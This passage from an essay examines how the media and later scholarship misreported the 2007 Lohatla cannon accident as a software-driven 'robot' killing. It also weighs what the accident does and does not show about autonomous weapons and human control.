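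Other writers were less cautious. Rich (2007) cited Wired in a short post on a computer security blog, and the post's title, *When Software Bugs Kill*, stated the suspicion of a software fault as fact. The same day, six days after the accident, the discussion site Slashdot carried the story as *Robotic Cannon Loses Control, Kills 9* (2007). The reader who submitted it was already using the accident to argue against automated weapons in general, complaining that people cared more about finding the glitches than about "reconsidering automated arms altogether".

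Some retellings added new errors. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) concluded from Young's remarks about the Mk V's automation that the gun was running fully automatically when it killed the soldiers. Two days earlier, Lekota had told parliament that the guns were in manual mode.

The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined two incompatible accounts. It repeated Lekota's figure of an eighth of a second for the length of the burst, but also reported that the gun stopped because it ran out of ammunition. Emptying a full magazine would have taken about 15 seconds. A week after Lekota's speech, Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) still described the gun as "spraying hundreds of high-explosive cannon shells".

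A few people disputed the robot stories at once. The day after running its own, Engadget reported that O'Halloran had called the deaths a tragic accident but "not a robot gone out of control". The blogger at Lemonodor had already mocked the technology site Gizmodo for the phrase "crazed robot".

The same post collected other stories prompted by the accident, and readers who already knew stories like these had a ready explanation for Lohatla. Shachtman had posted a video of a remote-controlled machine gun emptying its magazine and then turning towards the camera. He had heard, but could not confirm, that members of Congress were watching, and Lemonodor's sources said the gun was firing blanks. A commenter retold an old tale about the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun whose radar supposedly locked on to the exhaust fan of a latrine.

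*Unintended Consequences of Armed Robots in Modern Conflict*, a post on the blog MountainRunner, referred to "the robot killing in South Africa" and reopened a reader survey on unmanned vehicles in war. Another post that month quoted O'Halloran's doubts and said that the presence of automation can itself change the debate over an incident. The coverage of Lohatla supports this, since Slashdot and Wired would probably not have been interested in a mechanical failure in a gun with no computer.

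The technology columnist Annalee Newitz used the accident to argue against autonomous weapons in a column on 27 October 2007, which the personal blog andyjoejoe (2010) later quoted. In Newitz's account, the gun's computerised sight "went haywire" and the gun turned on the trainees and fired until it was empty. Newitz argued that computers inevitably fail, so the engineers should have refused to computerise the sight, and nobody should program weapons to act autonomously.

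The Lohatla accident does not support the general point about computers, though that point may be sound. With the barrels clamped, a faulty sight could have made the crew aim badly, but it should not have swung the gun through 90 degrees. A gun with a plain optical sight would have had the same weak pin.

The blogger who reposted the column in August 2010 did not mention the findings, which were by then more than two years old. The blogger worried that "computer error" would make it harder to say who was responsible for deaths in war. Coverage that blamed a haywire computer for the Lohatla accident similarly left out the people who maintained the guns, who sent a repaired gun straight back to firing beside other crews, and who decided whether to fit end-stops.

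### Was it a robot or an autonomous weapon?

O'Halloran and Shachtman disagreed less than it seems, because O'Halloran was describing an accident and Shachtman was describing a type of weapon. Shachtman called such weapons "robotic" because they pick out targets automatically, swing into position and need a person only to pull the trigger. Time's Techland blog, crediting Wired, similarly described cannons "capable of acquiring targets and reloading themselves". This is a fair description of an Mk V working with a Skyguard radar, and many people would reasonably call that a robot.

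At Lohatla, however, the barrels were clamped and the crews apparently had no radar, so the gun was probably using only one of the abilities that Shachtman and Time listed, automatic loading.

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines a robot more strictly, as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. It excludes machines that depend entirely on a human operator, such as a toy car on a wired remote control. An Mk V under radar control might meet this definition, but a gun that its crew has aimed and clamped is more like the toy car.

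The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower than "robot". It has no universally accepted definition, as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes, but the most cited one comes from a US Department of Defense directive, updated in 2023. That definition covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The crew at Lohatla had aimed the gun at targets to the north and, by Lekota's account, was firing it when it swung. It hit the neighbouring crews because its barrels swung towards them, not because anything in the gun had identified them as targets. Electric mode would not have changed this, because in that mode the computer limits where the barrels can move but does not choose what to shoot at. Even under radar control, a gun that fires only when a person pulls the trigger is at most semi-autonomous.

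*Meaningful Human Command* also describes autonomy more loosely, as a spectrum, but a clamped Mk V would still sit near the bottom, with other guns that load themselves. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa*, separate automated weapons, which repeat programmed actions within tight limits, from autonomous ones, which can change what they do in response to data. The Mk V's loader is automated in this sense, and no account of the accident describes gun 124 making any decisions.

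This would still be true if Young had been right about the software. A false command that starts a motor is a malfunction, as a broken pin is, and neither involves the gun identifying a target. Evidence that software killed the soldiers would therefore not establish that an autonomous weapon killed them.

### The accident in later research

Lin and his co-authors finished their study in December 2008, eleven months after Lekota announced the findings. They argue that it is reasonable to expect military robots to fail, because "it has already happened elsewhere", citing a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" that killed nine South African soldiers. They say only that the gun malfunctioned, but they discuss communication errors and software bugs immediately afterward, so a reader would probably assume a similar cause. Their only source for the accident is Shachtman's 2007 report.

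In the paragraph before the one on Lohatla, Lin and colleagues discuss SWORDS, a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun, which had reportedly pointed its weapon at friendly soldiers in Iraq. They give both the early report and the later denial, and warn that the full story had not yet emerged. They did not take the same care over Lohatla, although the official correction was almost a year old by then.

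Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former American infantryman, gives a more accurate account in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He dismisses the "breathless reports" of a rampaging robot and writes that the gun "was not an autonomous weapon". He thinks a mechanical problem is more likely than a software glitch, though he is less certain than the board was.

Some of Scharre's details still come from early press reports. He repeats the story of an artillery officer who risked her life to stop the gun, which is very doubtful because the burst lasted only a second or two. He also calls it a "remote gun", although it had a crew of four, and says its shells hit a single neighbouring position, whereas Lekota said they killed or injured soldiers all along the line.

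In 2023, *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, repeated the software story. It lists Lohatla among fatal accidents going back to 1979, when a one-ton robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant. According to the essay, "a possible software failure" made the gun swing wildly and fire "dozens of lethal rounds in less than a second". The essay gives no source for this, and the gun cannot fire that fast, because its two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second. The figure seems to combine the hundreds of shells in the first newspaper story with the eighth of a second in Lekota's speech.

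The essay mainly argues that governments should regulate all robots more closely, whether "intelligent" or not. Why the gun failed hardly matters to that argument. But the essay also warns that more advanced AI will cause more harm, and a software failure fits that warning much better than a broken pin does.

Oyewole and his co-authors open their 2025 article with the accident, which they call "epochal" for understanding automated weapons in Africa. They leave the cause open, writing that people believed it was a software error but that it "also suggested a mechanical failure". Their three sources for the accident all date from 2007, and one is by Engelbrecht. They omit the official findings, which Engelbrecht reported three months later under the headline *Software acquitted*.

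A likelier explanation is that the board's findings are hard to track down. The board's report is unpublished, so scholars can cite only a few local news stories about a press conference. But Shachtman's post had spread across the internet in its first week, and each scholarly work that cites it makes it look more authoritative to later scholars.

None of these works adds evidence of a software fault to the speculation of October 2007. Writers who want a documented case could use the Patriot, an American air defence system that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, reports that US Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made the system's tracking less precise the longer it ran.

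### Does the lesson hold whatever the cause?

Oyewole and colleagues argue that, "regardless of the cause", the accident showed that anyone could become a target of an automated weapon, including the people meant to control it. The word "target" goes too far, since the gun did not select anyone. The rest of the claim is true, because the gun killed soldiers from its own regiment.

In *Army of None*, Scharre develops the idea further by comparing a failing autonomous weapon to a "runaway gun", a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger because a part is worn. The gunner has to keep it pointed somewhere safe until someone breaks the ammunition belt. Scharre gives Lohatla as an example of how deadly this can be. He argues that an autonomous weapon would be worse, because a runaway gun hits whatever is in front of it, while a weapon that finds its own targets could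 keep attacking the wrong ones until it ran out of ammunition, perhaps with nobody there to stop it.

The argument is that if a gun that could not choose its targets killed nine people, one that could might kill many more. It does not require the Mk V to have been autonomous. But Lohatla is a doubtful example of a runaway gun in Scharre's sense. No public account establishes that gun 124 kept firing after its gunner let go, and the gun was deadly because of the direction in which it pointed.

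The accident gives better support to the claim that a fast-firing machine can do its harm before anyone can intervene. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the harm that a failing system can do before its operator corrects it the system's "damage potential". It depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. He distinguishes three kinds of control:

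- A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for a person's approval.
- A supervised system carries on unless a person intervenes.
- A fully autonomous system leaves nobody able to intervene in time.

At Lohatla the task was very dangerous, and the firing was over before anyone in the line could have taken cover.

The accident happened even though a gunner was at the controls and a safety officer was in charge of the shoot. This complicates Scharre's argument that militaries should keep a person in control as a fail-safe, because it suggests that a person right beside a fast weapon can still be too slow to stop it.

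Scharre could answer that the gunner may have limited the damage. If the burst ended because the gunner let go of the trigger, a gun that nobody could stop would have been far worse, because it could have kept firing until its magazine was empty. But no public document explains why the firing stopped, so it is unknown whether a human fail-safe worked or failed at Lohatla.

A physical barrier would have helped more than a faster gunner. Scharre describes a related safeguard on American warships with Aegis, a computerised air defence system. The weapons have no power until an officer turns a key, and in the demonstration he watched, the officer turned it back as soon as each simulated missile had launched. The key works regardless of what the software does. It would not have prevented the deaths at Lohatla, because the crew was supposed to be firing and the gun needed a limit on where it could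 fire.

The right remedy depends on the cause. A broken pin calls for inspections and perhaps a redesign, while a software fault calls for better testing of the code. If a weapon chooses the wrong targets, possible remedies include human approval of each attack, or a ban. A lesson that doesn't depend on the cause can only justify precautions that work in all these cases, such as end-stops or more space between guns and people. It cannot show whether a person or a machine should choose the targets, which is the main issue in the debate about autonomous weapons.

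Other accidents bear on that question more directly. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and Scharre concludes that their crews had trusted the automation too much. He thinks more vigilance could have prevented at least the loss of a Tornado jet, because testing had already shown that the system tended to mistake other objects for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Unlike at Lohatla, the deaths occurred partly because an automated system misidentified what it had detected.

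Lohatla best supports the claim that hidden defects in a weapon can endanger the people who use it. Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of the same type. The sheared pins are a mechanical version of this problem, but they did not all fail together, and most of them seem to have done no harm. A fault in shared software could affect all 48 guns at once, which is the possibility that worries Scharre. The accident also shows that hidden defects can occur without a complex system, because a pin is one of the simplest parts of a gun.

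Schneier on Security's essay makes errors about the gun, but its argument that accidents are preventable when people discuss them openly and experts examine them properly applies here. Lekota complained that nobody had told South Africa about the pin that failed abroad. More than 30 countries have bought guns of this family. Unless the SANDF or the manufacturer warned them privately, their armies had little more than a few newspaper reports from which to learn that the same part had failed at Lohatla.
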